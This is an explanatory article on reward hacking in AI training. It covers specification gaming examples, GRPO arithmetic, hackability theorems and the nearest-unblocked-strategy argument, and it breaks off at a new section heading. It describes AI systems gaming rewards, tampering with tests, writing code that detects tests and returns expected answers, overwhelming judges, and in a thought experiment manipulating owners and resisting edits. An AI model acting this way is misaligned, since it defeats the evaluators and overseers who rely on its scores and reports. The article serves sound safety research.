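# Reward hacking and adversarial reward design

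## What is reward hacking, and what counts as adding a constraint?

Reward hacking happens when an AI system raises its score in a way that fails to achieve, or harms, what its designers wanted the score to measure. Developers train many AI systems by adjusting them to increase a number called the reward. They choose that number largely because they can compute it. Their goal is usually harder to compute, and sometimes nobody has managed to write it down. When the reward doesn't match the goal, a system can earn a high reward while doing badly at what the developers want.

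The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that OpenAI was training software to play in 2016. Most people take the point of the game to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for getting round the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. Instead, the trained boat found an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

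The game score was a proxy, a measurable reward that stands in for the intended objective, which here was winning the race. The software's policy was the rule it used to choose each move. In a language model, the policy is the trained model itself. Circling the lagoon was an exploit, a particular way of earning reward without doing the intended task.

Rewarding only the completed task sometimes works, but a beginner may never finish and so never receive the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of reward hacking stories, gives the example of NetHack, an old dungeon game. A program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that an agent (a program that acts in an environment) has nothing to learn from if only wins are rewarded. Developers therefore train agents on the game's running score, which rises when the player kills monsters or collects gold. In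 a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters there indefinitely.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe the boat's targets as a badly designed shaping reward, which is a reward for steps along the way. Shaping does not change which behaviour scores best if the reward for each move equals the change in some quantity that depends only on the current state, such as closeness to the finish. A boat that ends a lap where it began then gains roughly nothing from shaping. Targets that reappear break that condition. Dharna and colleagues conclude that a designer has to examine the environment along with the reward, because they think the boat would probably not have learned to circle on a track without a lagoon.

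A surprising solution is not necessarily a hack. When the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol, it astonished experts, but the move helped to win the game, which is what its designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a researcher who only wants to test a learning algorithm may be pleased to see it find a loophole, while the same behaviour is a failure for somebody who needs the task done. Whether behaviour counts as a hack therefore depends on the intended objective, not on the system's motives. The US standards agency NIST takes this view of cheating on AI evaluations, and counts violations of the evaluator's intent whether or not the model broke an explicit rule in its instructions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) collects related terms, including *reward gaming*, *specification gaming* and *reward overoptimization*.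 *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) formalizes the idea mathematically.

### How training strengthens whatever scored well

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The policy produces some behaviour, a program or a person scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, whether or not that behaviour meets the intended objective.

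For language models, one widely used version is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model answers the same question several times, each answer receives a reward, and the algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers, and $A_i$ is the answer's advantage. A positive advantage makes similar answers more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, sampled 16 answers to each question.

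Suppose that four of the 16 answers pass a test and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. Each passing answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If one of the four passed by tampering with the test, it gets the same 1.7 as the three honest ones. If the question is so hard that only the tampering answer passes, its advantage is nearly 4. By this arithmetic, training reinforces an exploit most strongly on tasks that the model cannot yet do honestly.

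The comparison also means that if all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *NGRPO* (2025) tries to fix this weakness. An exploit that never appears among the sampled answers gets no reinforcement. But once all 16 answers use the exploit and pass, that group's rewards don't push the model away from it.

Any process that generates candidates and keeps the high scorers can produce reward hacking, even without this kind of learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) recalls an evolutionary search for a circuit that would keep time, which instead produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer. Reward hacking depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard a search or training process pushes the score up. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes the general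 problem: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also imagines a designer who notices that a cleaning robot's success goes up with the amount of bleach it uses. That may be true of ordinary cleaning, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain.

### What designers add to a proxy

Designers who see a failure like the boat's circling often keep the score and add something to it. A constraint, in the broad sense used here, is anything added to a proxy to rule out unwanted ways of scoring well, from a score deduction to a sentence of instructions. Several kinds involve a verifier, a program or model that decides whether an output earns reward.

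- A penalty term subtracts an amount from the reward when a named behaviour occurs. A racing game might deduct points for leaving the road.
- A hard constraint is a limit that the system has to respect whatever reward it could gain by breaking it. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, keep the verifier in a separate workspace that the agent cannot modify.
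- A validity check withholds the score unless some basic condition holds. KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast graphics-chip code, compares a program's output with a reference before timing it, as Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, describe.
- A second measure brings another quantity into the total. Guo and colleagues found their model mixing languages in its reasoning, so they added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language.
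- A judge with a rubric marks the output against a list. The judge is a language model used as a verifier, and the rubric is a list of weighted criteria that it marks as met or unmet. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train models on medical and scientific questions this way.
- A detector is a program or model that flags suspected reward hacking, for instance by noticing that a coding agent has edited the test files.
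- A written prohibition states the rule in words, such as a line in the prompt telling the agent to leave the tests alone.

The categories overlap, and how an addition enters the total reward can matter as much as its content. Guo and colleagues also reward their model for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required format. They add this format reward to the accuracy reward with equal weight, so a wrong answer in the right format still earns something. If they had made format a validity check instead, an answer would have earned a reward only if it was both correct and in the right format.

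Language-model training has a standard penalty of an unusual kind, since the behaviour it names is simply change. Developers keep a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning and charge the policy for drifting away from it. *DeepSeekMath* gives the usual form, applied at each token (a word or piece of a word):

$$r_t = r_{\varphi} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}$$

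The first term, $r_\varphi$, is the score from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict how good an answer is. The fraction compares the current policy's probability of producing the token $o_t$, given the question $q$ and the tokens so far, with the old copy's probability. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly drifting from the old copy is penalized. Researchers call this a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of that logarithm over the policy's own outputs. (GRPO puts a version of it into the training objective rather than the reward.) The penalty doesn't require a list of exploits, but it also penalizes improvements, because they too depart from the old copy.

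A constraint can lower a model's performance even when the model doesn't game it. The language reward slightly lowered the performance of Guo and colleagues' model, but Guo and colleagues kept it because people found the output easier to read. That trade is reasonable if readable reasoning was one of the goals.

### Designing for a search that looks for gaps

Adversarial reward design means writing the reward on the assumption that a capable learner will search for its gaps. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a learning system as having "an adversarial relationship with its reward function" because the learner may be powerful and can try many things, while the reward function is usually fixed and cannot respond. The term does not imply malice. To the learner, a bug in the code that computes the reward is just part of how the environment works.

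An adversarial designer checks what scores well besides good behaviour, and in particular which behaviour would score highest. In CoastRunners, this check leads to the lagoon. The more natural check, that good behaviour scores well, would not reveal the problem, because a boat racing round the course does hit targets and so scores tolerably.

The 2016 paper suggested making the reward function an agent that would search for situations that the learner rated highly but a human would not. Ten years later, Zhong and colleagues built a similar system from three language models. They call a verifier hackable if an agent can earn full reward without satisfying the instruction. One model, the hacker, tries to earn reward this way. A second, the fixer, patches the verifier against each exploit the hacker finds. The third attempts the task honestly, and the system keeps a patch only if this attempt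 still passes.

The third model guards against over-restriction, which occurs when a constraint also rejects honest solutions. Without that check, a fixer could defeat every exploit by rejecting everything.

### Faults in the specification and faults in the verifier

The right repair for an exploit depends on where the fault lies. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the robot flipped the block upside down to raise that face. The height measurement was correct, but the reward didn't require the block to be the right way up or to sit on the blue one. This is a specification fault. The boat race has the same kind of fault, because the game counted the targets accurately but the score didn't reward finishing the race.

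Dharna and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment in which people watched a simulated claw from a single angle and judged whether it was grasping an object. The policy learned to place the claw in the camera's line of sight to the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle even though the claw held nothing. The rule "grasp the object" was right, but the people acting as the verifier applied it wrongly, so this is a verifier fault. The experimenters added visual cues that made depth easier to estimate, and reported that this dealt with the problem.

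An automatic judge can fail in the same way. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark paper for AI agents, reports training runs that used the benchmark's own verifier as the reward. On some search tasks, the agent learned to fill its output with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model judge and led it to pass bad answers. The developers then added another constraint, a style check on every task, which prevented further reward hacking in their follow-up experiments. The report covers only one exploit in one set of tasks.

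*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits Mahmoud and colleagues with distinguishing the two faults for rubrics, which they call "rubric-design limitations" and "verifier failure". A rubric that never mentions concision has a design limitation, because even a perfect judge will pass a bloated answer. Verifier failure occurs when a criterion asks for two things and the judge gives credit to an answer that does only one. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a stronger judge greatly reduced verifier failure but did not make up for what the rubric left out. Even when a model was trained with a stronger judge, judges using the rubric preferred its new answers, while judges without the rubric preferred the answers it gave before training.

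*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier errors, writes $\rho^+$ for the rate at which a verifier rewards incorrect answers and $\rho^-$ for the rate at which it rejects correct ones. In its model of training with group comparison, these errors scale the learning signal by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. A verifier that passes 10 percent of wrong answers and rejects 20 percent of right ones therefore leaves 70 percent of the signal. The 10 percent is an average over the wrong answers the model currently produces. Training makes the rewarded ones more common, so an error rate that starts low can become high without any change to the verifier's code.

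The two faults are not always clearly distinct. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer to a mathematics problem through invalid steps, and a verifier that reads only the final answer passes it. The specification is at fault if the designer cared about the reasoning but asked only for correct answers, while the verifier is at fault if the designer's rule required valid reasoning and the verifier didn't check it.

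## Why does a metric with many terms still leave gaps?

A designer who finds a fault in a reward specification can add the missing terms. The reward for stacking Lego blocks, for example, could have included one term for keeping the red block upright and another for resting it on the blue one. Each added term describes the task more fully, but three mathematical results give reasons to doubt that enough terms would make the remaining gaps harmless. Each result depends on assumptions that real systems meet only in part.

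### Attributes that compete for a limited resource

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy includes only $J < L$ of them. The person's utility $U$, which measures how good the world is in their view, increases with every attribute. But raising an attribute uses up a shared resource, so the robot can't raise them all indefinitely. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

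One example is a website that ranks posts. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Users have limited attention, so the model requires the squares of the four quantities to add up to at most 100. The best balance sets each at 5, for a total of 20. If the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure, the highest score comes from raising those two to about 7.1 and letting the others fall to zero, for a true total of 14.1. Adding diversity to the reward raises the true total to 17.3, but community well-being stays at zero.

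Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resource on one that the proxy includes, so the state would not be final.

Their main theorem is about how bad the outcome can get. On the website, the loss stops at a total of 14.1 because negative quantities have positive squares and so also use up attention. Unlimited loss requires two conditions. First, for every utility level $u$, the feasible states with utility of at least $u$ must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than $u$. Second, some unmentioned attribute must have a low enough floor. Then, however low a utility level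 one picks, fully optimising an incomplete proxy takes the person to that level or below.

When attributes have diminishing returns, rewarding only some of them can raise utility at first and then lower it. Suppose there are two attributes, each contributing $-e^{-s}$ to utility at level $s$, and their levels can add up to at most zero. The first starts at −1 and the second at 1, so utility is about −3.1. A robot rewarded only for the first attribute raises that attribute's level and lowers the other's. Utility rises to −2 when both levels are zero, then drops to about −20 when they reach 3 and −3, and keeps falling for as long as the robot continues.

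The proof starts with the set of all feasible states whose utility is at least $u$. The set is compact, so some state in it has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can still lower an unmentioned attribute and raise a mentioned one, which gives a higher score than any state in the set. The highest scores therefore all lie outside the set, where utility is below $u$. The argument holds for a proxy with any number of terms, as long as it omits at least one attribute.

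Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to make the robot hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. Then, if the proxy scores the mentioned attributes as the person values them, any gain in score is an equal gain in utility. This is difficult because the robot has to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At each step, the person names the attributes where another unit of resource would currently add the most value. On the website, these are the ones that have fallen lowest. Small steps then reliably improve the person's situation if the robot doesn't waste resources, moves slowly compared with the person's reactions, and leaves the person able to change the proxy or switch the robot off. If the robot might destroy things for no gain, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee. Combining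 both remedies leads to the best possible state in the model, but requires both sets of assumptions. Patching a reward after each exploit is a cruder version of the second remedy, since the designer acts only once the damage is visible.

### Policies that can vary in every direction

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* considers only how two rewards rank policies and leaves out the shared resource. It defines a proxy and a true reward as hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Moving from one policy to the other would then raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

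In the paper's example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is also incomplete, but it isn't hackable if the robot must clean each room fully or not at all, because no choice then scores higher on the proxy than another while cleaning fewer rooms.

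The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random, even though its terms haven't changed. A robot that cleans only the attic, one time in ten, scores 0.1 on the proxy, while one that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0, although its work is worth ten times as much to the owner.

The paper's first theorem generalizes this. Suppose the available policies include an open set, meaning a region in which the designer could adjust any policy slightly in every direction and still have an available policy. Then a proxy that is not hackable must either be equivalent to the true reward, ranking all the policies identically, or be trivial, giving them all the same value. (The theorem also sets aside a trivial true reward.)

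The proof relies on the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the visit count, which measures how often policy $\pi$ takes that action in that state, with later visits counting for less. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward as an arrow in the direction that raises its total fastest. If the proxy's arrow and the true reward's arrow point in different directions, some direction runs partly along the first and partly against the second. A small step in that direction raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, and in an open set a small enough step always stays inside the set.

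Adding a penalty or a second measure changes the direction of the proxy reward vector. The new direction may be much closer to that of the true reward, but under this definition the combined proxy is still hackable unless the two directions match exactly. Considering only policies that score close to the best doesn't help, because those policies also include an open set.

When the list of policies is finite, however, the second theorem guarantees that every true reward has a proxy that is not trivial, equivalent to the true reward, or hackable. Gradually rotating the true reward's vector toward the opposite direction and stopping at the first tie between policies produces such a proxy. Because two policies must tie before they can swap places in the ranking, this proxy ranks some policies as equal that the true reward tells apart, but it doesn't reverse the order of any.

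*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem. The original version required only two policies with different visit counts. The corrected version also requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one straight line. If they do, as is always the case with just two policies, any proxy either ranks the policies as the true reward does, reverses that ranking or makes them all tie. The paper calls the omission a minor oversight, and the rest of the proof stands.

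Even the corrected theorem is of limited use to a designer, because finding the proxy this way requires already knowing the true reward. Also, when the list of policies is long, the first tie will often come after a very small turn, so the resulting proxy may be almost identical to the true reward.

### Effort moves towards what is measured

Economists studied a similar problem in pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in order to teach the basic skills on the test. If the teacher is indifferent to financial risk, and does some of both kinds of teaching, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus rate is

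$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

$B_1$ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and $B_2$ is the same for the unmeasured skills. The fraction, which comes from the teacher's costs of effort, is how much unmeasured teaching each extra unit of measured teaching displaces. The bonus should therefore reflect the value of the teaching it encourages minus the value of the teaching it displaces. If the two kinds of teaching support each other, the fraction is negative, so the bonus increases unmeasured teaching too and the best bonus is larger than $B_1$.

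The best bonus can be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a building contractor whose punctuality can be measured but whose care cannot, and suppose that the job is worthless without care. If the contractor can move effort freely between the two, any bonus for punctuality will lead them to put all their effort into being on time. A fixed fee works better, assuming that contractors will do some work without a bonus. Employers can also restrict competing activities instead of rewarding the desired one, and in this theory they should restrict those activities most when performance is hard to measure.

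Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this approach to AI systems. In their model an AI agent divides a fixed amount of effort among $N$ dimensions of quality, of which the evaluation covers only $K$. Each dimension has diminishing returns. The agent behaves as though dimension $i$ had the effective weight

$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if measured}\\(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if unmeasured}\end{cases}$$

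where $w_i$ is its true value to the designer, $r_i$ is its weight in the reward, and $\lambda$ is how far the reward, rather than the designer's own goals, drives behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that no unmeasured dimension gets more effort than it would under the ideal division, and that true value falls short of the best possible.

The proof uses the ratio of each dimension's effective weight to its true value, which is lowest for the unmeasured dimensions. If one of those got more effort than in the ideal division, every measured dimension would have to get more too, and total effort would exceed the fixed amount.

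An agent divides a total effort of 1 among three equally valued dimensions, and the output on each is the square root of the effort spent on it. If the effective weight is 1 for a measured dimension and 0.2 for an unmeasured one, effort is proportional to the square of the effective weight, so a measured dimension gets 25 times as much as an unmeasured one.

| Dimensions measured | Effort shares | True value |
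|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 1.73 |
| One | 92.6%, 3.7%, 3.7% | 1.35 |
| Two | 49%, 49%, 2% | 1.54 |
| All three | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 1.73 |

In this example, measuring a second dimension raises true value from 1.35 to 1.54. But the third dimension's share drops from 3.7 percent to 2 percent, because it now competes with two measured dimensions instead of one. If the work were only as good as its weakest dimension, as when a security flaw makes an otherwise excellent program unusable, the second measure would do harm by lowering the weakest output from 0.19 to 0.14.

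In the first row of the table, measuring nothing gives the best possible result because the agent then spreads its effort evenly. In this calculation, total effort is fixed, so a reward can only divert it. This is a limitation, because real training also makes models more capable.

Wang and Huang suggest using the ratio of effective weight to true value to predict which dimensions will get too much or too little effort. A designer has to compare the ratios across all the dimensions, because the differences between them shift effort. Wang and Huang state that a measured dimension gets too little effort whenever its weight in the reward is below its true value, but that doesn't follow. In the row with one measured dimension, lowering its reward weight from 1 to 0.9 still leaves it with 91 percent of the effort.

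### More tools mean more to measure

Wang and Huang also argue that evaluation will cover a shrinking share of quality as agents gain tools. Each tool adds at least one thing that can go well or badly, and so do many pairs of tools, for example when an agent passes one tool's output to another. With $T$ tools, they assume that the number of quality dimensions is at least

$$N(T)=T+\alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

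where $\alpha$ is the fraction of pairs that interact in a way that matters. Connecting one more tool costs about the same each time, but checking how it interacts with all the existing ones costs more each time. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the measured share falls towards zero.

Suppose every pair interacts and the developer can run at most two checks per tool. The last column below uses the effective weights and square-root outputs from the earlier example.

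| Tools | Quality dimensions | Measured | Share measured | True value, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 80% | 93% |
| 20 | 210 | 40 | 19% | 75% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 200 | 4% | 83% |

Coverage collapses, as Wang and Huang predict. They also conclude that the severity of reward hacking increases "structurally and without bound". Their proof of this assumes that distortion always grows as coverage shrinks, which their earlier result does not establish. In the table, the loss shrinks between 20 and 100 tools. When nearly everything is unmeasured, the few measured dimensions take a smaller share of the total effort, and the agent divides the rest evenly. With these weights, the loss never exceeds about a quarter of the best possible value, but it could be much greater if one unmeasured dimension mattered far more than the others.

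Having a single judge score the whole result might avoid the counting problem. Wang and Huang reply that a single score is only one dimension of feedback, however complex the judge. This isn't convincing, because in their own model the designer's true objective is also a single number that covers every dimension. A score covers whichever aspects of the work affect it, so a test of the final result can catch a failure in the handover between two tools without a separate check for that pair. The judge still has to notice the failure, which may be hard in a long and complicated piece of work.

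Wang and Huang acknowledge that the effect they describe weakens when effort on one dimension also improves another. For example, more careful reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so rewarding accuracy alone may also improve coherence.

### Hackable does not mean hacked

A proxy can count as hackable even if training would never reach the two policies it ranks wrongly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* acknowledges that its definition is strict and that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The paper gives the example of a dishwashing agent that solves climate change. A dishwashing reward misranks that policy, scoring it badly when it would do extremely well on the true reward, but the agent is very unlikely to come across it in training.

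In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward. They used small simulated environments, such as grids and branching trees, where an algorithm can calculate good policies directly. In each one they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make a series of proxies. They then increased the optimisation pressure on each proxy. The true reward rose and later fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. By the first theorem on hackability, every non-trivial proxy in the series that ranked policies differently from the true reward was hackable, so most hackable proxies probably did not show this decline.

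Their explanation again treats each policy as a point. The possible visit counts fill a shape with flat faces and corners, and optimisation moves along the faces towards the corner with the highest proxy score. The true reward rises as long as this path runs roughly in the direction that increases it, and falls if the path turns too far from that direction at an edge.

The 19.3 percent figure counts any fall in the true reward, however slight, and leaves out proxies for which the true reward levels off far below its best. It isn't an estimate for language models. The figure also depends on the choice of proxies. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* cites an earlier study in which researchers wrote the flawed proxies by hand, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

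A proxy can misscore every output and do no harm if it still ranks them correctly, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* with the example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. The location of the errors matters more than their number. Wahi calculates the effect of drawing several samples from five possible outputs and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. With one proxy, the overrated outputs are rare. As the number of samples grows, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as the rare outputs are selected more often. With a second proxy, the most overrated output is already the most common one, and the average true reward falls from the start.

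The size of the damage is a separate matter from whether a gap exists. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, the researchers note that small and rare reversals in a ranking are unlikely to be a serious safety problem. Wahi also gives a limit on how far the proxy's overestimate can grow during optimisation:

$$|g(\pi)-g(\pi_0)|\le M\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}}$$

Here $g$ is the average proxy reward minus the average true reward, $\pi_0$ is the original model, $M$ is the difference between the proxy's largest and smallest errors, and $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. If $M = 1$ and $d = 0.02$, the gap $g$ can change by at most 0.1. The bound doesn't guarantee that performance on the task improves.

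The unlimited loss in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result likewise requires unlimited optimisation and an attribute that can keep getting worse. In practice, training runs end, and many attributes can only get so bad. Some improvements also take no resources away from the other attributes, at least until the system is as efficient as it can be.

The resource and effort models are also too optimistic because both assume accurate measurement, so the only way to raise the score is to deliver more of what it covers. In practice, each new term needs its own verifier, and fooling that verifier may be easier for a system than doing the extra work.

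## Why does forbidding one exploit often lead to a similar one?

Designers often forbid exploits as they find them instead of trying to describe the whole task in the reward. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, explains why this may only lead to a similar exploit. Suppose a system's best-scoring option is X, and the designers add a penalty P that they think covers everything wrong with it. The new best-scoring option may then be X′, the option most similar to X that doesn't trigger P.

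Options similar to a forbidden exploit often score highly for the same reason the exploit did. Suppose a system designed to make people happy scores giving them heroin at 100, giving them cocaine at 98 and telling them jokes at 20. A penalty of 100 for giving heroin reduces its score to zero, so the system switches to cocaine and loses only 2 points. A penalty of a million would have the same result, because it still wouldn't apply to cocaine. The system picks the highest-scoring option left, which need not be the most similar one, so if cocaine had scored 10, the system would have told jokes instead.

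### A penalty for each plan

Arbital describes an AI whose goal is human happiness, defined in terms of people's brain states. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As the programmers make it more capable, it starts to consider new options, and plans to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a penalty, the first of several.

| What the penalty covers | What the AI plans next |
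|---|---|
| The AI giving people heroin | Giving them cocaine |
| The AI giving people any drug on the current list of prohibited drugs | Inventing a new drug that isn't on the list |
| The AI forcing any psychoactive drug on people | Building a separate machine to give them heroin |
| Any machine forcing heroin on people | Paying humans to do it |
| Anyone giving people happiness-producing drugs against their will | Advertising heroin so that people take it voluntarily |
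| AIs persuading people to use drugs | Altering people's brains to produce their own opiates |

All the plans produce a pleasant brain state and ruin the rest of the person's life. The programmers widen the ban each time, but no penalty covers this shared flaw. Widening the ban also makes it too broad. Once the penalty covers drugs given by anyone, the AI has a reason to shut down psychiatric hospitals, so the programmers have to write an exception.

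A patch can also appear to work for a while. After the last penalty in the table, the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish. It thinks of altering brains only later, when it has become too capable for the programmers to edit against its will. Testing the AI straight after the patch would have revealed no problem.

The story is a thought experiment, and some of its assumptions favor the programmers. They see each drug plan before the AI carries it out, and the AI neither hides its plans nor resists being edited until the end. Arbital accepts that an AI that reliably kept checking new plans with its users might never do serious harm, but advises against relying on this.

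### When the problem does not arise

The argument assumes that the system searches for any way to achieve its goal, so it can find a substitute when one route is blocked. It also assumes that the domain contains too many options near the forbidden one for designers to check them all, and that designers have no complete definition of what they value in that domain.

Tic-tac-toe is too simple for this problem to arise. If designers penalise playing in the centre, they can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them plays almost the same role. Chess is too complicated for anyone to list the good moves, but a program can identify exactly which final positions are wins, so its designers don't need endless patches to define good play. Arbital contrasts this with a weak early chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If its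 programmers forbid that, it may well move the queen to the left edge for the same reason.

Outside games, it is hard to define a concept completely even when there is a word for it. The word "poisonous", for example, covers a set of molecules with a very complicated boundary. An instruction such as "make people happy, but not in a bad way" sounds simple to people because they already know what "bad" covers. An AI that also knew this, and acted on it, would need no other prohibition. According to Arbital, several patches, or a set of examples labelled by people, probably could not convey that much.

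Reinforcement learning can meet the first condition even if the trained model does no planning, because the training process searches for high-scoring behaviour. When designers penalise an exploit the model has learned, the model will probably still produce variants of it, and training then reinforces any that escape the penalty. Researchers have seen this happen after patching automatic checkers.

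A new rule can also create new exploits. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders so that they could swap places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers changed the rules to make swapping slower. Lenat reported that the changes opened more loopholes than they closed, including one in which a damaged ship sank itself so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility.

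### Christiano's reply

In the comments on the article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that maximising a goal and excluding some bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty "looks totally doomed". But he doesn't expect anyone to build such a system. He thinks reasonable researchers will mostly explore designs that work, or that fail for subtler reasons. In his view, the argument counts against giving an AI any explicit, directly defined goal. He concludes that if people want something they can't define explicitly, they have to build a system that doesn't maximise an explicitly defined quantity.

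Eliezer Yudkowsky, who replied for the article, suggested that the real disagreement was about whether advanced AI systems will maximise anything over a rich set of options. He thinks they will. He took Christiano to be relying on approval agents, which are meant to choose actions a person would approve of. Yudkowsky bets that these will also turn out to be maximisers once someone works out the design in detail. If he is right, the approval rating is another proxy, and forbidding one way of winning undeserved approval could lead to a similar one.

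Developers of language models add ad hoc terms to explicit rewards, such as the style check that stopped an agent from overwhelming its judge with complicated code. Training pushes the reward up, but the trained model may not have the reward as its own goal. So even if Christiano is right that advanced systems won't pursue explicit goals, the argument would still apply to how developers train them.

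### Learning the rule behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, proposed treating the patches as evidence of what the designers want. His example is a cleaning robot that rushes its work and breaks a white vase. Its owner forbids breaking white vases, and the robot breaks a blue one. The owner then forbids breaking blue vases, then red ones, and so on. Armstrong suggests that the robot should work out what the patches are meant to prevent and conclude that it shouldn't break vases. He hopes that a varied set of patches could eventually allow a system to infer very different restrictions, such as a rule against imprisoning small children.

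Even the first patch, a penalty for breaking white vases, requires some learning, because the robot has to recognise white vases in any room and any light. If it learns the penalty from examples, the penalty may also generalise to similar actions, so a blue vase would be partly protected from the start. The same generalisation could make the robot refuse to dust vases.

The proposal works only if the intended rule is easier to learn than the other rules that fit the same patches. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours, which helps. But if a person gives rewards by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits may be that button presses are good, whatever the person meant by them. Armstrong himself worries that the system might learn to manipulate the human. This could happen because people write patches only for the harm they notice, so "don't let the owner see broken vases"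 fits the patches just as well as the intended rule does.

The system must also act on the rule it infers. A robot could understand that its owner wants all vases kept safe and still break a green one if it loses points only for breaking vases of the listed colours.

### Lists of permitted actions

Arbital recommends listing what an AI may do instead of what it may not. When an AI becomes capable of something nobody has thought about, a list of permitted actions blocks it, while a list of forbidden actions would let it through. If the AI in the happiness story had been allowed only to organise files, tell jokes and take out the rubbish, the programmers would have blocked every plan in the table, including the brain alterations, without having to foresee any of them.

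Allowing an AI to take only approved actions can restrict it too much. A Go program limited to moves that experts already approved of could not have played AlphaGo's Move 37. People often want a more capable AI because it may find solutions they haven't thought of, and somebody would have to approve each of these before the AI could use it.

Designers who list permitted actions instead must still decide where the boundaries lie, and an exploit can fall within those boundaries. A coding agent that may edit only the program's source files can't tamper with the tests, but it can still write a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. A list of permitted actions works best where designers can describe a narrow set that is safe and sufficient for the job.

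### Hospital death rates and palliative care

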